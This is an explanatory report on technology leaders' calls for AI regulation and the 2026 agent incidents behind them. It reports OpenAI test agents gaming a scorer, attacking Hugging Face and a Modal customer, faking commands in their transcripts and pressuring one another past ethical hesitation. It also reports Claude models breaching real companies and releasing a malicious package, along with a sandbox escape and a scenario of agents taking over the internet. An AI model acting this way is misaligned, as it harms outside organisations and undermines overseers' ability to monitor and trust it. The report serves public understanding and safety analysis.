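# Technology leaders' calls for stricter AI regulation after the advance of autonomous agents

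## Who is asking for AI regulation, and what had they said before 2026?

During 2026 the heads of several leading artificial intelligence (AI) companies asked governments to regulate their industry more strictly. They included Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models; Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; and Demis Hassabis, co-founder and chair of the AI laboratory Google DeepMind and chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet, which also owns Google. Their companies compete directly, and each man has asked, to a different degree, for rules that would also bind his own company.

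Their statements came closest together on Monday 30 November 2026, the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT's release. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *AI leaders beg*, report that all the top laboratories spoke out within hours of each other. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a possible US law. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argued for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Hassabis endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep AI under human control. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Burnham had spoken to Amodei and Hassabis two days earlier and pressed both on what governments should be doing, and this may partly explain the timing.

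Mustafa Suleyman, who runs AI at Microsoft, also said that week that "there is no path forward without regulation", and Elon Musk, whose company makes the Grok models, had backed the direction of an earlier Amodei essay in September. It is less clear how much these leaders agree on. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compared the public positions of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI and found a variety of proposals without clear rules.

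### The terms they use

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. OpenAI's GPT-4 was a frontier model in 2023 but is far behind the frontier today. An *AI agent* is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps, using software tools and accounts with little human direction. For example, an agent can open a faulty program, change it, run it and try again, whereas a chatbot only answers questions about it.

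*Alignment* means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend, and *misalignment* is the failure to do so. A person can ignore a misaligned chatbot's bad answer, but a misaligned agent takes actions. The most extreme worry is *loss of control*, when people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. That worry grows with *superintelligence*, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work.

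*Recursive self-improvement* is the process in which AI systems build more capable AI systems, which then do the same faster. Some disputes about whether it has started arise because people define it differently. In *Policy can still work on short timelines*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) say it begins when AI can autonomously train a more powerful successor, and warn that progress could then slip out of human control. Burnham's office uses the term for systems that could build themselves without human control, which makes the loss of control part of the definition. Under either definition, an AI that only speeds up its developers' work does not qualify.

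### 2023: a pause letter, a licence and a one-sentence warning

Requests for government control of AI began before the agents of 2026. The companies asked for strong government powers in 2023, backed away from that position over the next two years, and returned to it in 2026.

The first demand to draw wide attention came from outside the companies. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key developer. Failing that, the letter said, governments should impose a moratorium. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would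 audit. The letter also asked policymakers for longer-term measures, including new regulatory authorities, tracking of highly capable systems and large stocks of computing power, auditing and certification, and liability for harm that AI causes. It cited OpenAI's own statement that at some point it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and argued that this point had arrived.

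Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak were among more than 1,100 early signatories of the letter, and the count later reached 31,810. Amodei, Altman and Hassabis did not sign. No leading laboratory paused and no government stepped in. Fortune (2023) pointed out at the time that the letter demanded verification without describing how anyone would carry it out. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI's November proposal also leaves open who would check that laboratories comply.

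Altman proposed a different remedy on 16 May 2023, before a subcommittee of the US Senate's Judiciary Committee, when Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses for two or three reforms. According to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the hearing, Altman first proposed a new agency that would license any AI effort above a certain scale of capability and could revoke the licence. Second, he wanted safety standards with specific tests that a model must pass before release, such as a test of whether it could copy itself and escape onto outside computers. Third, he wanted independent auditors to check the results, so that this was not left to the company or the agency alone. When Senator Lindsey Graham suggested that an agency should be able to put a developer out of business by revoking its licence, Altman agreed. He said the United States should act first and then set standards for other countries,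 and he cited the International Atomic Energy Agency as a precedent.

Altman told Senator Mazie Hirono that the licence was meant for the approach to artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work, and not for what models could do in 2023. Later that month, in a post that The Decoder reported, Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, warned that applying similar standards to far weaker technology would water down the focus on superintelligence. So OpenAI was asking for strict regulation that would begin at a later date, which it could help decide.

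IBM's witness at the same hearing, Christina Montgomery, opposed a new agency and wanted rules on risky uses of AI rather than on the technology itself. Senator Dick Durbin could not recall large companies ever coming before the Senate to plead for regulation, and summed up their message as "stop me before I innovate again". The full headline of VandeHei and Allen's column, three and a half years later, is similar: "AI leaders beg: Stop us, please!" Durbin also doubted that Congress would respond quickly or with enough expertise, and Congress never created the licensing agency.

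Two weeks after the hearing, the heads of the three laboratories, Altman, Amodei and Hassabis, signed a much broader statement. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research and advocacy group, published it on 30 May in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). It was a single sentence declaring that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, also signed, as did executives from Microsoft and Google, but no leader at Meta did. By signing, the people building the technology put on record that they thought it might kill everyone, but they did not commit themselves to any action. The statement named no measure and no government that should take one, which probably helps to explain how so many rivals and critics could sign it.

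Amodei gave the same Senate subcommittee more detailed proposals on 25 July 2023. *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (Amodei, 2023) recommended three kinds of policy. The United States should secure the AI supply chain, from chip-making machines to the trained models on companies' servers. It should fund research on how to measure what models can do, since the science of testing was in its infancy. It should also set up a "testing and auditing regime", led by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal measurement agency, that would require new models to pass safety tests during development and before release. Amodei compared AI models to cars and aeroplanes, which are useful but can kill if badly designed. He accepted that rigorous standards might slow development substantially, including at his own company, and wrote that this "may be a necessary outcome" given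 how hard AI systems were to control.

By the summer of 2023, two of the three chief executives had asked Congress to require models to pass tests before release, which amounts to a power to block release. Four days before Amodei testified, seven companies had announced voluntary commitments at the White House that included this kind of testing. Amodei told the senators that legislation could go further and make it compulsory, but Congress passed no such law.

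In the testimony, Amodei also sorted the risks of AI by when he expected them. He listed bias, privacy and misinformation as short-term risks, and expected that in two to three years AI would be good enough at science to help people cause large-scale destruction, above all with biological weapons. Anthropic had spent six months with biosecurity experts testing whether models could fill in the difficult steps of making such weapons, and found that they could fill in some, though incompletely and unreliably. He placed systems that escape human control in the long term. He thought that danger was real but too abstract for lawmakers to handle directly, and advised them to practise on the nearer risks.

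### 2024: a bill that could have passed

SB 1047, a California bill by state senator Scott Wiener, gave the companies a specific proposal to support or oppose. It would have required developers of the largest models, those costing more than $100 million to train, to write and follow safety plans and to be able to shut a model down. The state's attorney general could have sued developers who did not comply.

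Anthropic first offered to support the bill if it was amended. Developers had already begun publishing their own safety frameworks, which promise stronger safeguards once a model reaches a dangerous level of capability. Anthropic told legislators that its own framework was effective, and a reasonable burden for any company rich enough to train a model the bill would cover. But the amendments it wanted were substantial. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #40* lists several: abolish the planned state office for frontier models, drop a duty on cloud companies to identify customers who buy large amounts of computing power, remove references to criminal penalties, and "greatly narrow the scope of pre-harm enforcement". The last change would let the state fine a company for breaking the law only if the violation caused harm or created an imminent risk to public safety.

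That request fits poorly with what Amodei asked for a year earlier and what he asks for now, because tests before release are meant to allow action before anyone is hurt. The positions could still be consistent, since Anthropic may have distrusted a new state office more than a federal measurement agency, or thought the tests of 2024 too crude to base penalties on. But when a bill had a chance of passing, Anthropic, which had asked for the strictest testing in 2023, worked to weaken enforcement before harm occurred.

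A committee adopted many of the amendments on 15 August. Six days later Anthropic (2024) wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but added that it was not certain of this. The letter was lukewarm but friendlier than most of what the industry sent. Google and Meta wrote to Wiener with their concerns, according to a Reuters story in ThePrint, and Meta argued that the bill would make California unfavourable for developing AI. OpenAI held that regulation should be left to the federal government. This was consistent with Altman's 2023 proposal for a federal agency, but Congress had no comparable bill close to passing, so waiting for one meant having no binding rule.

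The Center for AI Safety's newsletter cites polling in which 82% of California voters supported the bill's core provisions, though the centre's lobbying arm co-sponsored the bill. Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

### 2025: publish your plans, or leave us alone

After the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, Anthropic narrowed its requests to disclosure. It noted that more than 16 companies had promised to follow safety and security plans, and asked governments to enforce transparency about those plans and to help measure the most serious risks, partly through outside evaluators. A transparency rule of this kind requires a company to publish its plans for handling dangerous models but doesn't give anyone the power to block their release.

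Altman's position shifted much further. On 8 May 2025 he testified to the Senate again, before the Commerce Committee, at a hearing titled "Winning the AI Race". Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, reports that Altman, Microsoft's president Brad Smith and the heads of two computing companies urged lawmakers to take a hands-off approach. Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S*, describes a friendly audience and a session about beating China. Altman now said that requiring government approval before a model's release would be "disastrous". The blogger thezvi, in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, reproduces the forecaster Peter Wildeford's comparison of this remark with Altman's 2023 licensing proposal. One guess in that post is that Altman was representing his business and fitting in with the mood.

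The guess is hard to prove, but the political setting did change. In 2023 senators of both parties were asking how to control AI, but by 2025 Donald Trump was president again and the committee was asking how to build more of it. The models had become far more capable by then, so if Altman had been going by the danger alone, he should have wanted stricter rules than before.

That same month House Republicans put a ten-year ban on state AI laws into a budget bill. Amodei opposed it in a *New York Times* essay in June 2025. He called the ban too blunt for a technology changing so fast, because it would stop states from acting while Congress had nothing to replace their laws. He proposed instead a federal transparency standard requiring frontier developers to publish how they test their models and what they do about the risks. The Senate removed the ban in July by 99 votes to 1, and California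 enacted a transparency law that September. Congress did not enact the federal standard, which was much less than Amodei had asked for in 2023.

The strictest demand of 2025 again came from outside the companies. In October the Future of Life Institute published a *Statement on Superintelligence*, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. Unlike the 2023 letter, the statement had no six-month limit and applied well beyond the next generation of models. Hinton and Bengio signed, and the institute has since counted 134,015 signatories. The heads of the leading laboratories did not sign, and no government has adopted the ban.

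In his November 2026 essay, Amodei still rejects stopping or pausing AI development as infeasible and undesirable, in part because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He gave the Senate nearly the same reason in 2023.

### The return to blocking powers

The companies' own requests became stricter again from mid-2026. In July Hassabis, Altman and Amodei each published a plan for regulation. Constantin (2026), in *AI’s biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*, found that they agreed on independent testing and a US-led body but disagreed about how large a role Washington should play. On 12 September Amodei published the first part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Altman agreed within hours. By 30 November Amodei was suggesting that the government should have authority to block the training of a model as well as its release. "The only way to ensure universal compliance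 is to mandate it in law," he wrote.

In 2023, Altman and Amodei had both already asked Congress for rules that would apply during AI development. The licence Altman proposed would have covered any effort above a certain scale of capability, and Amodei wanted new models to pass safety tests both during development and before release. Blocking a training run makes more sense if the model may be dangerous inside the company that builds it, before its release.

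In July 2023, Amodei had classed this danger as a long-term risk. He reasoned that most AI systems at the time only conversed with users, and that problems controlling them would arise as they gained autonomy and the ability to act directly on the world.

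## What did AI agents do in 2026 that alarmed the industry?

By the summer of 2026, AI agents had the autonomy that Amodei had expected only in the long term. In July, without anyone asking them to, several hundred OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for developers to share. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives this incident as one of his two reasons for wanting to slow AI development. The other is AI's growing role in building its successors.

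### The test

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, using a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent receives software with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, which proves that it got in. OpenAI switched off some of its usual safeguards because they would have hidden what the models could do. It ran each agent in a sandbox, a virtual computer that was supposed to have no internet access and no contact with other agents. But the agents could install software from a shared internal server.

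About 95% of the agents that later took part in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI had trained this model to be persistent and to work with other agents. The remaining 5% or so of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already publicly available.

ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of its tasks have no solution because the program cannot be broken into through the intended flaw. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of the tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents later discussed with each other. OpenAI had given some agents enough computing time to run for days, so an agent with an impossible task could keep looking for another way to pass.

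On 8 July one of these agents found that it could leave messages for others on the shared server. The main source for what followed is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published on 26 August 2026 by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and the reasoning the models write out before acting. They counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board by 13 July, and more than 70,000 messages and files.

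Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. They could have submitted it and received full marks. But some had read the research paper that describes ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained the flag and fail them for cheating. Hundreds of agents spent the next few days trying to fool this check, which OpenAI's version of the test did not include.

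### The attack on Hugging Face

On 9 July an agent took over a computing environment that a customer rented from Modal Labs, a cloud company, and the group later used the environment as a base. Modal's chief technology officer confirmed this second victim to Axios (*OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing*, 2026). On 10 July another agent found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed on the internet. Early the next morning the same agent found a way to make a Hugging Face server return data that should have been private.

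Hundreds of agents then stopped what they were doing and joined in. METR looked at 533 agents that had already been on the board for at least four hours and found that over 90% quickly took part. By that afternoon, the agents were running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI calculates that they went from controlling part of one machine to having administrator-level access across several groups of servers in under 13 hours.

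METR found that the agents mostly attacked Hugging Face for clues about how the test's scorer worked, since they already had a method for producing the answers. Early reports, including one in The Decoder, wrongly said the agents wanted to steal the answers. Platformer, a technology newsletter, made the same mistake and corrected it after METR's investigation. OpenAI still says looking up solutions online was a main reason for the attacks, though it accepts that many agents kept attacking days after they had the correct flag. METR's explanation fits that fact better. It is also more worrying, because agents looking for a general way to deceive whatever graded them would not necessarily stop once they had the answers.

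### How the agents worked as a group

One agent became a coordinator and sent about a tenth of the assignments on the board while it was active. Agents that received its assignments often passed parts of the work to others. The agents developed rules for claiming shared resources, asking others to wait and vetoing a plan. When one agent accidentally impersonated another, the group began using cryptographic signatures to prove which agent had written a message.

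Some agents risked failing their own tasks to help the rest. Several set traps that would report on the scorer after they had submitted their work and shut down, too late for the information to benefit them. Others acted as recruiters, looking for agents with little computing time left and pressing them to run risky experiments. In his essay, Amodei calls the group a "fanatically devoted collective".

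That description is a little too strong. Agents overwrote each other's work and ignored requests to pause, and one gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky plan. The agent that invented the traps removed its own shortly before submitting because it judged the risk to its score too high.

Many agents also recognised that the attack was off limits, but most of them went ahead because of the goal and pressure from other agents. In one case that OpenAI describes, an agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as permission. Other agents called the attack unethical and left, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

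The agents also tampered with the records of their own actions. In at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, an agent appeared to run one command while it ran another. The cases METR found were small, obvious tests, and the agents' written reasoning was always about fooling the scorer, never people. But human investigators rely on the same transcripts, and METR could not rule out that it had missed subtler fakes.

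### How the companies found out, and what it cost

Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, reports that the company's AI-assisted monitoring had flagged an attack by an autonomous agent system, but that the company did not know which model was behind it. Hugging Face had to analyse more than 17,000 logged events to reconstruct the attack. The commercial AI models it tried first refused to process the attack data because their safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker, so it used GLM-5.2, which anyone can download and run.

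OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. OpenAI's agents had also attacked the company's internal network and gained full administrator access to a group of research computers, which set off an alert on 19 July. OpenAI linked the two incidents on 20 July and made its role public a day later.

OpenAI had missed earlier chances to intervene. Agents had been leaving each other messages during training since May, and late that month one of OpenAI's teams noticed both the messages and forbidden internet access. On 27 June a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using a message board, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. A week later the agents' activity crashed the shared server. OpenAI rebuilt the server, which happened to erase the board, and restarted the tests on 7 July,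 but the agents had a new board the next day.

The damage was small for an intrusion this deep. The agents ran commands on 41 Hugging Face servers, took credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models or datasets it hosts. The only customer content the agents reached was solutions to hacking tests, in five datasets, according to Hugging Face's later timeline, as cited by the security company Elastic. OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data.

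### What OpenAI and METR concluded

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and wrote that it should never have happened. It traced the agents' behaviour partly to training. Complex forms of cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and the training then reinforced them. OpenAI also found that agents rarely gave up on impossible tasks and that they adopted goals from one another without much question.

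OpenAI's account also contains the best argument that ordinary products are less dangerous than the incident suggests. The company later built a test to measure how often its model attacks infrastructure during ExploitGym. The attack rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software. OpenAI also has AI monitors that read agents' reasoning, but it had not applied them to the tests where the incident occurred. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate is probably somewhat optimistic, because OpenAI had used lessons from the incident to improve its monitoring.

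METR did not examine OpenAI's safeguards, how the behaviour arose in training, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. OpenAI set the scope and could remove confidential material, though METR states that it disclosed any removal important to the conclusions. A bigger weakness is that the investigators could not read most of the material themselves. They left much of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, and found that these agents often adopted the attackers' point of view uncritically. METR's counts are therefore best read as estimates. The main events are more certain, since Hugging Face and OpenAI each reconstructed them from their own records.

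### Anthropic's incidents and other cases

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases, the earliest from April, in which Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding with the contractor that ran the test environment.

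The three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the company was real, and in none did it stop for that reason.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. It had earlier written that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026.
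- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped once it concluded that the company was real.

Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach by the end of July had noticed the break-in.

Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, but changed its position within weeks. In early August the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test in which the institute had deliberately given it access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. This later explanation is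 more convincing, because an open internet connection explains how the models reached real companies but not why Opus 4.7 carried on after recognising that one was real.

Anthropic also studied the cause by training a model on 80 flawed exercises in which cheating could earn a high score. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox and attacked outside companies' systems, much as OpenAI's agents had. Anthropic's public models did not misbehave to the same degree in those simulations. Every leading developer trains models on scored exercises, and Anthropic admits that some flawed ones still get past its checks. This supports Amodei's argument that each company should act as if the OpenAI incident had happened to it.

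METR had documented dozens of other cases across the major AI companies before August, according to The Decoder. By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most from May or June, according to Fortune. The low number of later cases may mean that the controls OpenAI added in July worked, or that the company had not yet found or disclosed more recent cases.

The most diplomatically damaging case occurred in June, when an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of the breach until September. The Australian publication Information Age reported that the prime minister considered the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". OpenAI also faces a US Senate inquiry, and the European Commission reportedly plans formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic.

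### The rise in hacking ability

These incidents came soon after a jump in what the models could do. In April Anthropic restricted its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of its hacking ability, and let only selected organisations use it to secure their software. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos model escapes test sandbox during testing* (2026) reports that the model got out of a sandbox during a safety test and messaged the researcher in charge. The researchers had told it to try to escape, so the test is evidence of its ability but not much evidence of what it would do unprompted.

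Some observers suspected hype. In June, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* It found that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend in exploiting software flaws, but that the practical gain in finding them was less clear. An attacker generally needs both abilities, because a model that only exploits known flaws can do little against a company that has fixed them. In July, OpenAI's agents found and exploited several previously unknown flaws, but hundreds of agents were pooling their discoveries, so this doesn't settle how much a single model can find alone.

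People have also begun to use agents deliberately for attacks. On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to the trade publication CyberScoop. The agency considered the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not new in kind, and judged that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* similarly describes the attacker's speed and autonomy in the Hugging Face incident as new, but its moves as familiar.

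### Could such a group take over the internet?

Amodei accepts that the July incident hurt no one and did minimal economic damage. His most alarming claim is that within 6 to 12 months, a similar group of agents, equally misaligned but more capable, could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers under one controller. He estimates that the damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars. Counted from the essay's publication in September, that period runs from March to September 2027.

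The incident directly supports part of this. Agents attacked outside companies without being told to, and hundreds of them divided up the work and passed it on when individual agents shut down.

A network of agents spanning the internet is an extrapolation from a far smaller attack. The agents compromised 41 servers at one company and some of OpenAI's own machines. They also depended on OpenAI's computers to run the model. The attack faded when a large share of the agents stopped at once early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish. A hijacked home computer can carry out commands but is far too weak to run a frontier model. To survive an attempt to shut it down, a group of agents would have to stay hidden inside an AI company or get the model running on powerful computers elsewhere.

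The evidence on how persistent the agents were is mixed. After OpenAI wiped the first message board, the agents built another within two days. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found access keys the earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator control. But when Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July, those METR describes mostly noted the error and waited, or reported it to the others. They hardly resisted, though the agents leading the attack had already stopped, and none of the group had been trying to survive a fight with human defenders. Nobody has yet seen how a group trying to do that would behave.

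Amodei also assumes that future agents will be as misaligned as those in July, but there is some evidence against this. Anthropic tests its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox and counts how often they use files or credentials from outside it. Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios, and its successor Mythos 5.2, released in November, did so in 3.1%, according to the trade publication Help Net Security.

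A low rate may offer less protection than it seems to. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in July, so the 1,200 that used the message board were at most about 6% of the total. Most of these agents joined the attack once they found each other. Testing agents one at a time would miss this effect.

The results may also be misleading because newer models more often suspect that they are being tested. A model that behaves well because of this suspicion may behave worse without it. Mythos 5.2 voiced the suspicion more often than other recent Claude models, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. In December the UK AI Security Institute reported that an early version had considered that it might be in an alignment test in 96% of cases. It is also dangerous for a model to mistake reality for a test, as Mythos 5 did when it decided that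 the real internet was a simulation and then released its malicious package.

The July incident is therefore good evidence that agents can behave in the way Amodei fears, but much weaker evidence that an attack would be as large as he predicts. His predicted dates depend mainly on how quickly the models improve.

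## How far is AI already speeding up its own development?

Amodei's other reason for wanting a slowdown is that AI progress has sped up. In September he wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to build the next generation of AI. He calls this recursive self-improvement and thinks it is starting across the industry.

No company has reported an AI that can train its own successor unaided, so there is no public sign that AI has begun improving itself by the stricter definition of Hashim, Irwin and Ford. At Anthropic and OpenAI, AI does a growing share of the research, but people still direct the work.

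### How the loop works, and what slows it

A developer can make a model more capable by training it with more computing power, or by finding methods that get more out of the same computing power. To find a better method, researchers come up with an idea, write code to test it, run an experiment and interpret the result. They then use the ideas that worked in the next large training run. AI agents can take over some of these steps. If that speeds up the research, a better model arrives sooner, and it can take over more steps or do them better.

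The computing power and time that experiments need can slow this loop. Agents that propose ten times as many experiments still have to wait for chips to run them. Researchers also often have to see one result before they can design the next test. More chips allow more experiments at once, but they don't shorten a chain of experiments that depend on each other.

Research judgement is a third limit, because someone has to decide which problems are worth solving and whether a small improvement is real or due to chance. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher giving a personal view that some colleagues dispute, argues that faster coding helps much less when other work is the bottleneck. If researchers spend half their time on work that AI can't speed up, even instant coding can at most double their output.

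Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so AI's contribution has to keep growing just to maintain the faster rate of progress.

### METR's measurement at Anthropic

The best outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Well-specified tasks have a clear goal and a clear way to tell whether the model reached it.

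The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's central estimate that the models were improving at 1.9 times the previous pace, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

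The result depends quite heavily on how METR did the analysis. Other reasonable choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4. METR says this lower figure may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. Anthropic's models also now score close to the maximum on many of the benchmarks, which makes further progress hard to measure.

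METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration, though it thinks other factors played a part in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. But it found that AI could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training. Researchers at Anthropic told METR they had seen "signs of life" suggesting that it could soon do so.

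Readers can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The missing material includes estimates of how fast Anthropic's methods are improving and details of its bottlenecks. Anthropic said it removed the information because it could speed up other developers, which is plausible, and METR was free to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions. The public still has to take the 80% figure largely on trust, and METR says that much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations.

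If the pace of Anthropic's progress has really doubled, AI must be speeding up the researchers themselves by much more than a factor of two. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, estimates the speed-up in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Suppose that better methods and larger training runs had each provided half of Anthropic's earlier progress. For total progress to double while training runs grow at their old pace, methods have to improve three times as fast. Research needs both labour and chips for experiments. In Cotra's simple model, where the two matter about equally, tripling the pace of discovery with the same chips takes nine times the labour. Allowing for ideas getting harder to find, she arrives at very roughly ten times.

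Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which fits her estimate. But self-reports like these are weak evidence. In May, METR reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that a staff survey in it provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of the small sample and how Anthropic had framed the survey (METR, 2026).

### OpenAI's figures on its own agents

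*Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, which OpenAI published on 18 November, estimates the share of research tasks from staff that the company's agents complete without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated share rose from 23% in March to 46% in October.

Success rates varied widely around the average, depending on the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI still describes people as central to AI development.

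In an earlier report, *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had completed their tasks, and left out cases where the outcome was unclear. Researchers also choose which tasks to hand over, which could bias the trend in either direction. They may learn which tasks suit the agents, or they may hand over harder ones as the agents improve. So the doubling since March is good evidence that agents became more useful to OpenAI, but it doesn't mean they can do 46% of a researcher's job.

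By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work in its research organisation. The number of experiments per researcher was also the highest since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, though researchers had more computing power too. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning, and humans had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

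OpenAI believes it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which carries out well-defined tasks under human direction. It wants to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but admits it doesn't yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published his own warning at the same time. He called for mandatory safety rules and for companies to slow down voluntarily, according to Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*.

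### Can AI judge which experiments to run?

If AI development continues to rely on human judgement, that reliance could become the main limit on how much AI can speed it up. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested one part of this judgement, the ability of a model to design experiments and learn from the results once someone has given it a problem.

The researchers wrote eight research tasks, such as choosing training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. The model being tested proposed each experiment, and a separate coding agent, the same in every run, carried it out. Each attempt had 40 hours of computing on one H100, a powerful AI chip. They also recruited 24 human experts, who worked with the same coding agent and the same amount of computing time, and used the best human attempt on each task as the standard.

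The score compares how much computing the model and a human expert needed to reach the same result. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempts, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. A run with Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a human expert.

The efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results has doubled only about every 15 months, with no sign of acceleration. Models have mainly become quicker at reaching a good answer, which still helps a company short of chips.

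The models also had weaknesses. The strongest human experts measured how much results varied by chance and ignored improvements smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether an improvement was real. For four tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn also tested a version that hid the scoring method, because real research often has no clear score. The two models they tested were about half as efficient on this version, although with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance.

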